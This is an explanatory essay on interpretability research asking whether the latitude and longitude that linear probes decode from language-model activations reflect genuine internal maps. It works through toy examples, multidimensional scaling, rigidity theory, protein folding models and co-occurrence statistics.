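# Whether Coordinate-Like Representations in Sequence Models Are Spatial Maps

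## What probes measure and what would count as a map

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next turn of a route. Researchers can often recover positions from the numbers such a model computes internally, even though nobody gives it a map. In the best-known case, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and fitted a simple formula to turn the resulting numbers into latitude and longitude. When plotted, the predicted positions form a recognisable picture of the continents. For the largest model, they score 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

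People disagree about what the picture shows. Gurnee and Tegmark take it as evidence that language models learn rich representations of space and have some ingredients of a "world model", a coherent internal model of whatever produced the training text. In the philosophy paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) warns against concluding too quickly from such a match that a model represents the world. A model might track only how words occur together in text, and those patterns might mirror the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also raise a more mundane possibility, that the model records which country a city is in and the fitted formula supplies the geography. The dots would land in roughly the right places in all of these cases.

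### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the transformer, the dominant design, processes these vectors. Each vector starts out generic and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance, so the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" comes to carry information about the class. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, across a corpus that can run to trillions of words. No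 one sets a city's coordinates as the target, though coordinates do sometimes appear in ordinary text.

An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. In the Llama-2 models it contains between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size. Many place names take up several tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark use the activation at the last one, by which point the model has processed the whole name.

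### Probes, held-out data and R²

A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. "Linear" means that each prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, usually with a constant added. To fit a probe for position, researchers stack the activations of *n* places as the rows of a matrix *A* and the true coordinates as the rows of a matrix *Y*. They then look for the table of weights *W* that minimises

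‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. This is ridge regression. The language model does not change, since researchers fit the probe separately afterwards.

With thousands of weights for each coordinate, a probe has plenty of room to memorise quirks of the places it was fitted to. Researchers therefore fit it on some of the places and score it on the others, the held-out data. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

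R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A probe that always guessed the mean would have an R² of 0, and a bad one can score below 0 on held-out data. Even a high R² can leave large errors. An R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.09, or 0.3, times the standard deviation of the coordinate. For places all over the world, an error that size can easily put a city in the wrong country.

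A good score shows that a probe can decode position, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner call this sort of decoding "merely correlational" and describe causal intervention as the remedy, which means changing the model's internal state and observing its behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

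The researcher also chooses what the probe looks for. A linear probe for latitude can find only combinations of activations that rise steadily toward the north, but a model might encode location in some other way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the encoding is linear. Its method fits flexible smooth functions of location and predicts them from the activations of the smallest Llama-2 model, using 17,381 of the American places that Gurnee and Tegmark collected.

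### Five things a probe might be reading

A hypothetical town has six landmarks in two districts, Old Town in the south-west and the Hill in the north-east. A surveyor has recorded each landmark's position in hundreds of metres east and north of the corner of a map.

| Landmark | District | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | Old Town | 0 | 1 |
| Market | Old Town | 2 | 0 |
| School | Old Town | 1 | 2 |
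| Hospital | Hill | 8 | 9 |
| Station | Hill | 10 | 8 |
| Mill | Hill | 9 | 10 |

Suppose a sequence model trains on thousands of written accounts of walks around this town, and a probe then recovers the surveyor's figures fairly well from the model's activations. At least five kinds of encoding could explain this result.

A *coordinate map* gives each place a position in one shared frame, from which the model derives distances and directions. If the church is at (0, 1) and the hospital is at (8, 9), the hospital is 800 metres east and 800 metres north of the church, or about 1.13 kilometres away in a straight line. This follows from the coordinates even if no walk in the training text connects the two. The coordinates of six landmarks determine the distance and direction between all fifteen pairs.

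A *relative-position encoding* records where something lies relative to a reference, such as the walker's goal. For a walker at the school heading to the station, it would hold "900 metres east, 600 metres north". A walker leaving the church for the market and one leaving the hospital for the station would get identical codes, because each has to go 200 metres east and 100 metres south. If every walk in the data ended at the station, position relative to the goal and position in the town would differ only by a constant, and no linear probe could separate them.

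The model might instead store a set of pairwise facts: the church is next to the school, the market is about 220 metres from the church, the hospital is north of everything in Old Town. This is a *constraint encoding*. Such facts limit the possible layouts of the town, sometimes to a single one, but the model has not worked out the layout. A probe is trained on the true coordinates and may work it out itself.

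A *group-membership code* holds only the district of each landmark. A probe reading this code does best by placing every Old Town landmark at that district's centre, (1, 1), and every Hill landmark at (9, 9). The six east–west positions have a mean of 5, and their squared deviations from it add up to 100. The probe's squared errors add up to 4, so R² is 0.96, and the north–south result is the same. The town is contrived, but this score is higher than the one for the world map, even though the code does not distinguish the church from the market. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the same problem at the scale of countries, where a probe could add up "is in country X" features, each weighted by that country's latitude, and so learn the world's geometry from its own training targets.

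Finally, a *transition graph* represents which moves lead from one place to another. For example, crossing the green leads from the church to the school, and taking the hill road leads from the school to the hospital. The graph contains no distances or angles, so it would stay the same if the hill road were ten kilometres long or doubled back on itself. A model could use it to give faultless directions. A probe may well recover rough positions from it too, because places a few moves apart tend to be near each other.

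Real cases may well be mixtures of a group code and a coordinate map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something in between, where the model encodes each place as a blend of the nearest reference points in a hierarchical mesh of coarse and fine points.

Every coordinate depends on a choice of origin, so no model can encode "absolute" position. Latitude is measured from the equator, longitude from a line through Greenwich, and the surveyor's figures from the corner of a sheet of paper. If the surveyor moved the origin to the station, every figure in the table would change but the distances would not, because subtracting one position from another cancels the origin. The table is a map because all six landmarks share one origin and one pair of axes, so subtracting the positions of any two gives the correct displacement between them. A code whose origin changes whenever the walker picks a new goal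 lacks this property, however precise its numbers are.

It also does not matter that a model's frame will differ from the surveyor's, because a linear probe learns the conversion. But the probe corrects distortions just as easily, so a high score can hide them. If the model's internal town were squashed to a tenth of its proper width, distances computed inside the model would be badly wrong, while a probe that multiplied the width by ten could still score close to 1.

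### Maps and graphs in psychology

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about animals since Edward Tolman's article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" appeared in 1948. Tolman proposed that animals form representations of their surroundings that are more than chains of associations, and that they can learn them without immediate reward. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the article through later psychology badly distorts its meaning. The claim that a cognitive map is Euclidean, with places at coordinates in a continuous space, came from John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel in 1978 and became the dominant view among neuroscientists.

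Its main rival is the cognitive graph. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, a 2021 review by Peer, Brunec and colleagues, defines this as a representation of space by nodes (locations) and links (path segments), with no global coordinate system. A topological graph records only which locations connect, so it is a transition graph. A labelled graph adds local lengths and angles, which makes it close to a constraint encoding, but these labels need not be consistent with one another across the whole environment.

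People can often improvise a detour without anything like an accurate map. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) had volunteers in virtual-reality headsets explore a hedge maze on foot for ten minutes and learn where eight objects were. The volunteers then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route, and on 40% of trials a barrier blocked the way. The 32 volunteers included in the analysis reached the right object on 53% of direct trials and 60% of detour trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. Of the successful routes, 63% of the direct ones and 90% of the detours were new to the person walking them, so simple memory of routes can't explain the results. People also tended to pick the shorter of two paths with the same number of junctions, so they must have had some idea of length. But when Chrastil and Warren asked people in an earlier experiment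 in the same maze to walk in a straight line to an object, the average error was around 70 degrees, and guessing would give 90. A sequence model that finds its way along new routes may likewise lack an accurate map.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. People learn to navigate virtual mazes with "wormholes" that no flat plan could depict, and often report nothing odd. Peer and colleagues note that participants may attribute the oddities to their own inattention.

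Telling a map from a graph is hard even with a living subject to test. Peer and colleagues point out that straight-line distance and path distance are correlated in most realistic environments, so a brain signal that tracks one will usually track the other. One study that separated the two distances found signs of both, in different parts of the hippocampal region, and the review concludes that maps and graphs can coexist in the same person. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* observes that, in principle, the labels on a graph could become so accurate that pointing at unseen objects would no longer distinguish it from a Euclidean map. Behaviour on such a task therefore cannot settle the question alone, which is one reason to look inside the system.

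### Correspondence and use

We also need to interpret what we find inside a model. Many philosophers hold that some representations work like maps, because their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. More technically, a structural correspondence assigns an external thing to each internal item, so that a relation *V* holds between two items exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things assigned to them. For the town, the items might be activations, *V* might be "within a certain distance in activation space", and *H* might be "within 300 metres on the ground".

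Correspondence alone does not make something a map, because it is too easy to produce. If someone writes the name of a landmark in each of six books and calls two books linked when their landmarks are within 300 metres of each other, the links correspond perfectly to nearness in the town, but the books are still not a map. Nicholas Shea, in *Exploitable isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), therefore adds a second condition. A correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system actually uses it.

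Place cells in the rat hippocampus are the standard illustration. Each cell fires mainly when the animal is in one location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, the network runs through sequences of cells without input from the animal's current position and uses the links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the rat exploits a relation *between* cells. A cell that only fires at a certain location would be closer to a detector, and Artiga (2026) notes that structural theories treat mechanisms that use correspondences as significantly different from detectors. A probe could still read position very accurately from enough detectors.

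Williams applies these conditions to language models and divides exploitation into two parts. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to respond to the internal relation in question. Slight differences in colour between neurons, for example, might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to certain relations. Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who took the vector that moved a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it in other contexts, where it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. This result concerns one kind of vector offset, and sensitivity to distance in activation space would need separate evidence.

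The other part is success relevance, which requires that the system does its task well *because* the correspondence holds. A text-only model may have difficulty meeting this requirement, since its task might have nothing to do with the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about geography even though it correctly predicted what people write. Williams decides which task counts by what the training rewarded. Pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction, rewards probable text whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings rewards answers partly for being correct, or at least for seeming correct to the raters, so it does more to encourage structures that match the world.

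By this standard, the task of the Llama-2 models in the map experiment is to predict text, because they were base models without the later stage. (Williams mistakenly says that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the language models on text about places and dates. They trained only the probes, so special training cannot explain the result.) Geography could still be useful for predicting text. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and Williams likewise allows that a model might work out the facts as a step towards predicting the likely words.

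Whether it does is an empirical question, and Williams proposes a test. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a layer to match the real world more closely, then to match the statistics of words more closely, and see which change improved performance more on the model's own task. The test requires the two structures to differ somewhere, and they probably do. For example, "Australia" very likely appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Interventions that strengthen or weaken only the match with real geography do not provide this comparison. Williams concludes only that text-only models may represent the world in this way and that nobody has yet shown that they do.

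### Four questions for any finding

These distinctions give four questions to put to any report of a map inside a sequence model.

1. Is position decodable? A good R² on held-out places is enough for a yes. All five encodings can pass, the district code with 0.96.

2. Is the geometry right? Distances and directions inside the model should match those on the ground before a probe has stretched anything into shape. A district code fails, because it puts the church, the market and the school at the same point. A bare transition graph will usually fail too wherever the roads wind.

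3. Does it extend to new regions? One can fit a probe on Old Town alone and then apply it to the Hill. If the model has one frame for the whole town, the hospital should come out to the north-east, at about the right distance. If it has only district labels, the probe has never met the label for the Hill and has nothing to go on.

4. Does the model use it? One can edit the activation of a walker at the church so that the probe reads "market", and see whether the model's directions become the right ones for somebody at the market. A more demanding edit would put the walker at a spot between landmarks that no account ever mentioned. A model that navigates by coordinates should still head off in a sensible direction from there, whereas a transition graph has no entry for the place.

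## How distances between places determine coordinates

Anyone who has the fifteen distances between the six landmarks can work out the map of the town without being given any coordinates. The distances leave open only where the map sits on the page, how it is rotated and whether it is mirrored. This is why a constraint encoding is so hard to tell from a coordinate map.

### From distances to a layout

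The standard method for turning distances into positions is classical multidimensional scaling, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to plot people's judgments of how similar things are. A simple example is a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, with corners labelled A, B, C and D anticlockwise from the bottom left. Suppose we know only the six distances between the corners: 4 for AB and CD, 3 for BC and DA, and 5 for the two diagonals.

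The first step is to square the distances.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

Squaring helps because the squared distance between two positions *x* and *y* splits into three terms:

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2 *x*·*y*

The dot product *x*·*y* is the product of the two east–west coordinates plus the product of the two north–south coordinates. It describes how the two places lie relative to each other. The other two terms each depend on only one place, so we can remove them by subtracting averages.

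This second step is called double-centring. We subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. Every mean here is 12.5, so an entry *d* becomes −½(*d* − 12.5).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | −1.75 | −6.25 | 1.75 |
| B | −1.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | −6.25 |
| C | −6.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 | −1.75 |
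| D | 1.75 | −6.25 | −1.75 | 6.25 |

Each entry is now the dot product of two corners' positions, measured from the centre of the rectangle.

The last step is to find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. The eigenvalues are 16, 9, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 16 is (−½, ½, ½, −½) and the one for 9 is (−½, −½, ½, ½). Multiplying each of these by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the two coordinates of every corner, which puts A at (−2, −1.5), B at (2, −1.5), C at (2, 1.5) and D at (−2, 1.5). The points lie in a plane because the other two eigenvalues are zero, and a third dimension would need a third positive eigenvalue.

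The distances determine this layout only up to rotation, reflection and translation, because none of those changes a distance. The method puts the centre at (0, 0) and the direction of greatest spread along the first axis, which may not match any compass direction. To match the result to a real map, we need some places whose positions we already know. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard procedure that uses such places to find the best rotation and reflection. A linear probe does a similar job, but it can also stretch and shear.

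The method can work even when the distances are rough. Dokmanić and colleagues applied it to train times between five Swiss cities. These times are an imprecise measure of distance because the trains run at different speeds and the tracks bend around lakes and mountains, but the resulting layout, once rotated and scaled, fitted the real map remarkably well. They call the result anecdotal, but the timetable contained most of the information needed to map the cities, without ever mentioning latitude.

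A linear probe can even do without the eigenvectors. Suppose a model stores three numbers for each place, its squared distances to corners A, B and D. Expanding the squares gives

east = (*d*A² − *d*B²) / 8  north = (*d*A² − *d*D²) / 6

For corner C, the squared distances are 25, 9 and 16, and the formulas give the correct coordinates, (2, 1.5). Both formulas are weighted sums of the stored numbers, so a linear probe would recover the coordinates with an R² of 1, even though the model would hold only the squared distances from each place to three others.

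### When some distances are missing

A real model is unlikely to hold the distance between every pair of places, so it matters how many distances are enough to fix their layout. The four sides of the rectangle are not enough. If the sides were rods joined by hinges, the frame could lean over until it was nearly flat, and the diagonal AC could take any length between 1 and 7 without changing the sides.

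Adding a fifth rod of length 5 along AC turns the frame into two triangles that share a side, so it can no longer move. But two layouts still fit the five lengths, and only the sixth distance, from B to D, distinguishes them. In the rectangle, D lies on the opposite side of AC from B, and the distance is 5. In the other layout, D is folded over onto B's side, and the distance is 1.4.

Mathematicians call a framework rigid if the only continuous motions that preserve its lengths move it as a whole. They call it globally rigid if the lengths allow only one layout, up to rotation, reflection and translation. The braced frame is rigid but not globally rigid. A layout of *n* places in a plane has 2*n* coordinates. Shifting and turning the whole layout account for three degrees of freedom, so rigidity requires at least 2*n* − 3 distances, or five for four places.

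The distances must also link the right pairs of places to determine a unique layout. *Globally rigid graphs are fully reconstructible* (Garamvölgyi, Gortler and Jordán, 2021) states the exact conditions for four or more places in a plane, provided they are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three in a line. The network of known distances must stay connected when we remove any two places and stay rigid when we remove any one distance.

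If removing two places splits the network, one part can fold over the line through those two, as D folded over AC. *Rigidity of Graph Joins and Hendrickson's Conjecture* (2010) explains why the other condition is needed. If the frame needs a particular rod to be rigid, we can take that rod out, flex the frame until the gap is the same length again, and put the rod back. This gives a different layout with all the same lengths.

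Six landmarks in general position can meet both conditions with ten of their fifteen distances. Suppose five landmarks form a ring around the sixth, and the known distances are those between neighbours in the ring and from each of the five to the centre. These distances form five triangles that share the central landmark. Any one triangle could be flipped on its own, but then the ring would not close. A model with the right ten distances would therefore have enough information to determine the layout of the whole town, while nine distances could fit several layouts. In three dimensions, the corresponding conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

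### When only comparisons are available

Text often implies that one city is nearer than another without saying how far away either is. In the rectangle, such comparisons show only that one pair of opposite sides is shorter than the other and that the diagonals are longest. This is true of every rectangle that isn't a square, from nearly square to very thin. The comparisons also can't determine scale, because doubling the size of a layout changes none of them.

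Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, considers the case where we know, for every three places, which of two is closer to the third. As the places fill a region more densely, any layout that respects all the comparisons approaches the true one, up to scale, rotation, reflection and translation. This extended a 2014 proof by Kleindessner and von Luxburg, which also required comparisons of the distances within two separate pairs of places. Arias-Castro also showed that, with these added comparisons, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between places.

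Cities lie on a globe, though, and the proofs for flat space do not carry over automatically. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a sphere. Because the sphere's radius is given, the scale is fixed, and enough comparisons of distances determine the points up to rotation and reflection. These results hold in the limit of very many points. Comparisons among a finite set of points always leave some uncertainty about their positions, but with thousands of cities it could be small. In principle, then, a model could contain only comparisons of which cities are nearer or farther, without any distances, and still hold nearly all the information in a map.

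### Contacts and coordinates in protein models

Some protein models represent pairwise relations and coordinates in separate parts of the system. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. ESM-2 is a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in these chains. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* describes two ways to extract contacts, or pairs of residues that are close together in the folded protein, from ESM-2. The first fits a predictor to known contacts, using how strongly ESM-2's attention links each pair of residues. The second needs no known structures and measures how changing one residue shifts the model's predictions for the others.

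Neither method gives coordinates. To get those, the folding system ESMFold adds two components trained on known structures. The first, the "folding trunk", has 48 blocks and keeps one vector for each residue and another for each *pair* of residues. The second, the structure module, turns these vectors into three-dimensional coordinates. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, fitted linear probes to the pair vectors and recovered the distance between residues with an R² of about 0.9 in the late blocks. They got similar scores in two other folding systems, OpenFold and Boltz-1.

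They also tested whether ESMFold uses this information. In 600 proteins, they multiplied the pair vectors by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module. Larger factors made the predicted protein expand and smaller ones made it contract. In another test, they pushed the vectors for only certain pairs along the probe's direction, towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, which could make a stretch of protein fold into a hairpin.

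Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, also looked for distance information in the vectors for single residues and found almost none. ESMFold makes several passes over a protein, and between passes the predicted structure goes back into the trunk as a table of distances sorted into ranges. Adding features from the trunk to ESM-2's final vectors raised a classifier's score for detecting contacts by 0.318, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gain does not show that ESM-2 lacks the information, because the baseline used only vectors for individual residues, whereas the two extraction methods measure how residues affect one another.

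A probe on the trunk thus finds accurate distances that the system demonstrably uses, and the coordinates appear only in the next component. These distances are the same for a protein and its mirror image, so the handedness of the predicted structure must come from something else.

### Coordinates from word counts

Places that are close together tend to appear together in text, and this might be enough for a language model to represent their geometry, even though it has no separate component for geometry and isn't given a table of distances. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the geometry that counts of words appearing together should produce. The theory is about static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words it occurs with. Karkada and colleagues computed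 theirs from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000.

They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their overall frequencies. Each entry is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The entry is 0 if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that. The maximum is 2. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec, a well-known embedding method, roughly amounts to finding this table's strongest eigenvectors and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The same steps produced the corners of the rectangle when applied to the double-centred table.

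The theory's main assumption is that, for a family of words such as months or places, *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance *d* between the two things the words name. We can then write it as *C*(*d*), where *C* is a function that typically falls as *d* grows. March and April, for example, would co-occur as strongly as October and November. Karkada and colleagues checked this for months and for years in the Wikipedia counts and found that an exponential decay fits well. They call the property translation symmetry because shifting both words by the same amount does not change *M*ᵢⱼ.

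This symmetry determines the eigenvectors. Take the twelve months around a ring, and multiply the table by a wave, cos(*kx*), that completes a whole number of cycles in a year. For the month at position *x*, the result is a sum over the steps *a* to all the months:

Σ *C*(|*a*|) cos(*k*(*x* + *a*)) = [Σ *C*(|*a*|) cos(*ka*)] · cos(*kx*)

The sine terms cancel because a step forward and an equal step back have the same weight. This leaves the original wave times a number that does not depend on the month, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number in square brackets is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sine waves. When *C* falls off smoothly, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because cos(*ka*) stays close to 1 over the short steps where *C* is large.

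The two strongest components of the month vectors are therefore a cosine and a sine, each with one cycle per year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so it forms an open curve. For places, the waves run across the map, and the slowest ones change gradually from one side of a country to the other.

### Why a linear probe finds latitude

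A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and a coordinate is a straight line: it rises steadily from one edge of the map to the other. If we scale a coordinate *x* to run from −1 to 1, its Fourier series is

*x* = (2/π) (sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …)

The probe reconstructs *x* as a weighted sum of the sines in the embedding. On a ring, the slowest wave alone accounts for 61% of the variance in *x*, and the slowest six for 91%. On a line with two ends, if co-occurrence falls off slowly compared with the length of the line, the slowest component is close to half a cycle that climbs from one end to the other. This half-cycle is nearly straight, so it accounts for almost 99% of the variance by itself.

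Karkada and colleagues also derived a bound on the error. Suppose the probe uses only the strongest *r* components, and the places form an even grid in *D* dimensions that wraps around at the edges. Let ε² be the share of the variance that the best-fitting probe misses. For a large grid,

ε²(*r*) ≤ (6/π²) / [(*r*/*V*)^(1/*D*) − √*D*/2]

where *V* is 2 in one dimension and π in two. For large *r*, the bound shrinks like *r*^(−1/*D*), so it falls as 1/*r* for a timeline and as 1/√*r* for a map. To halve it, we need about twice as many components for years and four times as many for places. The difference arises because only waves that run exactly north–south help with latitude and only waves that run exactly east–west help with longitude. All the diagonal waves take up components and contribute nothing.

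The bound applies only to the places used to fit the probe, and the error can be much larger on held-out places. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to the embeddings of 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. As the probes used more components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, as many as there were years to fit, that error vanished, but the error on the other years rose sharply. Penalizing large weights, as in ridge regression, removed the spike.

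The theory has no exact solution for places as unevenly spread as the American states. For the 48 contiguous states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence decays exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically. They then plotted the strongest patterns on a map next to those from the Wikipedia embeddings, EmbeddingGemma (a model that turns sentences into vectors), and the activations of Gemma 2 2B (a small language model from Google). In all of them, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country.

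This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years. Karkada and colleagues chose the decay's two parameters by eye and judged the match the same way. They left out the strongest pattern in Gemma 2 because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Their prompt for that model, "The location of the US state x", also pointed it towards geography. Still, the experiment shows that an assumption about distance alone can produce patterns much like those in a language model's activations.

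The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles about them distort the usual pattern of co-occurrence. Williams wanted cases like this, where the structure of the words differs from the structure of the world, and here the geometry follows the words. A static embedding could hardly do otherwise, since it is built only from word counts, but a language model can also use context. "May" sits out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb, but when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, Gemma 2 moves it towards its proper place over successive layers.

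### Deleting the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested this account on the months by removing the co-occurrences that supposedly create the map. They set every month–month entry in the table to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The researchers left May out when choosing the view because the word has another meaning. The dot products between the new month vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

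The months' co-occurrences with other words still carried the information. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues shrank the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, kept the month–month entries at 0, and the months formed a circle again. When they used the non-seasonal words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in the wrong order. As they added more seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of those words. Relations to seasonal words alone are therefore enough to place the months, much as distances to known corners are enough to place a point.

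Their explanation uses a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year, *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a peak time *t*ᵢ and becomes more likely as *t* approaches it:

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

where *g* is a bump centred on zero that averages out to zero over the year. Suppose that, once the time of year is given, words occur independently. Averaging over the year then gives

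*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)]

for some function *K* that depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from a plausible story about how people write.

The same model explains why the deletion did so little. If *N* words share the seasonal pattern, the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to *N*. The twelve months contribute 144 entries however large *N* is, so when *N* is large, deleting those entries barely changes the strongest eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions is also essential, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the whole table, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns, which are shared across the vocabulary as a whole.

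Karkada and colleagues suggest that the argument also applies to geography, though they ran the deletion only on months. If they are right, removing every sentence that mentions two cities would leave the map largely intact, because words for rivers, languages and regional foods would still carry information about where the cities are. Since simple word counts could produce this result, finding a map after such a deletion would not by itself show that the model had reasoned its way to the geography.

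### Format and use

Decodable coordinates can therefore come from purely relative statistics. A linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from vectors derived from the co-occurrence table, even though no entry in the table gives a position. This is why researchers can use static embeddings as a baseline for claims about language models. A similar derivation applies to models that learn from walks on a grid.

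Such vectors could still be a map. The waves give every place a position in a single shared frame, and a later layer with the right weights could read off latitude as easily as a probe does. Surveyors also build maps from relative measurements, so the source of the information does not determine its format.

But these vectors distort the distances between places. According to the theory, the squared distance between the vectors of two places is 2(*C*(0) − *C*(*d*)), which levels off as *d* grows. Suppose co-occurrence decays exponentially, with a characteristic length of 500 kilometres. Two cities 3,000 kilometres apart then have vectors only about 2% farther apart than two cities 1,500 kilometres apart. A model that estimated distance by comparing whole vectors would distinguish neighbours well but barely separate far places from very far ones. A probe would still recover the coordinates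 well, as it would with the squashed town.

A timetable contains most of the information in a map, so finding that information in a model does not show that the model has a map. Only the format of the information and how the model uses it can distinguish a map from the alternatives. ESMFold is a clear case on both counts, because engineers built a component solely to turn pairwise relations into coordinates, and researchers could observe changes in its output. A language model would have to learn any such step itself, somewhere in its ordinary layers.

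## Reading latitude and longitude from language models

Researchers recovered geography from text well before large language models existed. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan worked out the relative locations of cities from how words occurred together in news articles. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Other researchers fitted regressions to static word embeddings and predicted the coordinates, populations and GDP of countries and cities.

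In one of the first attempts with transformers, Bastien Liétard, Mostafa Abdou and Anders Søgaard (2021) probed several early models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The models predicted them no better than word2vec did. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) treats this result as the closest precedent for the present debate. Larger models in the study seemed to encode more geography, but the largest had 345 million parameters (adjustable weights), about 1/200 as many as the biggest Llama-2.

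### The Llama-2 experiments

Gurnee and Tegmark used far more places. Their world dataset has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other sites from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, limited to places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. A second dataset covers 29,997 places in the United States, and a third covers 19,838 in New York City, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing. They ran each place name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted a ridge probe at every layer.

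They also fitted nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 hidden units, to see whether a more flexible formula would predict latitude and longitude more accurately. The table gives R² on held-out places, with the nonlinear probe's score in brackets.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.22 (0.20) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 (0.92) | 0.83 (0.82) | 0.24 (0.23) |
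| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 (0.93) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.36 (0.31) |

The extra flexibility never added more than about 0.02, so a linear probe can recover almost everything the models encode about location. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompting for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. The Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's 2 trillion, did much worse.

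To give the probes less room to memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted them to only the strongest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. With few components, the probes already ranked places fairly well from south to north and from west to east, but a high R² required many more. They interpret this gap as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly. In their view, location accounts for enough of the variance to appear in the top dozen components, and the probe needs the rest to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

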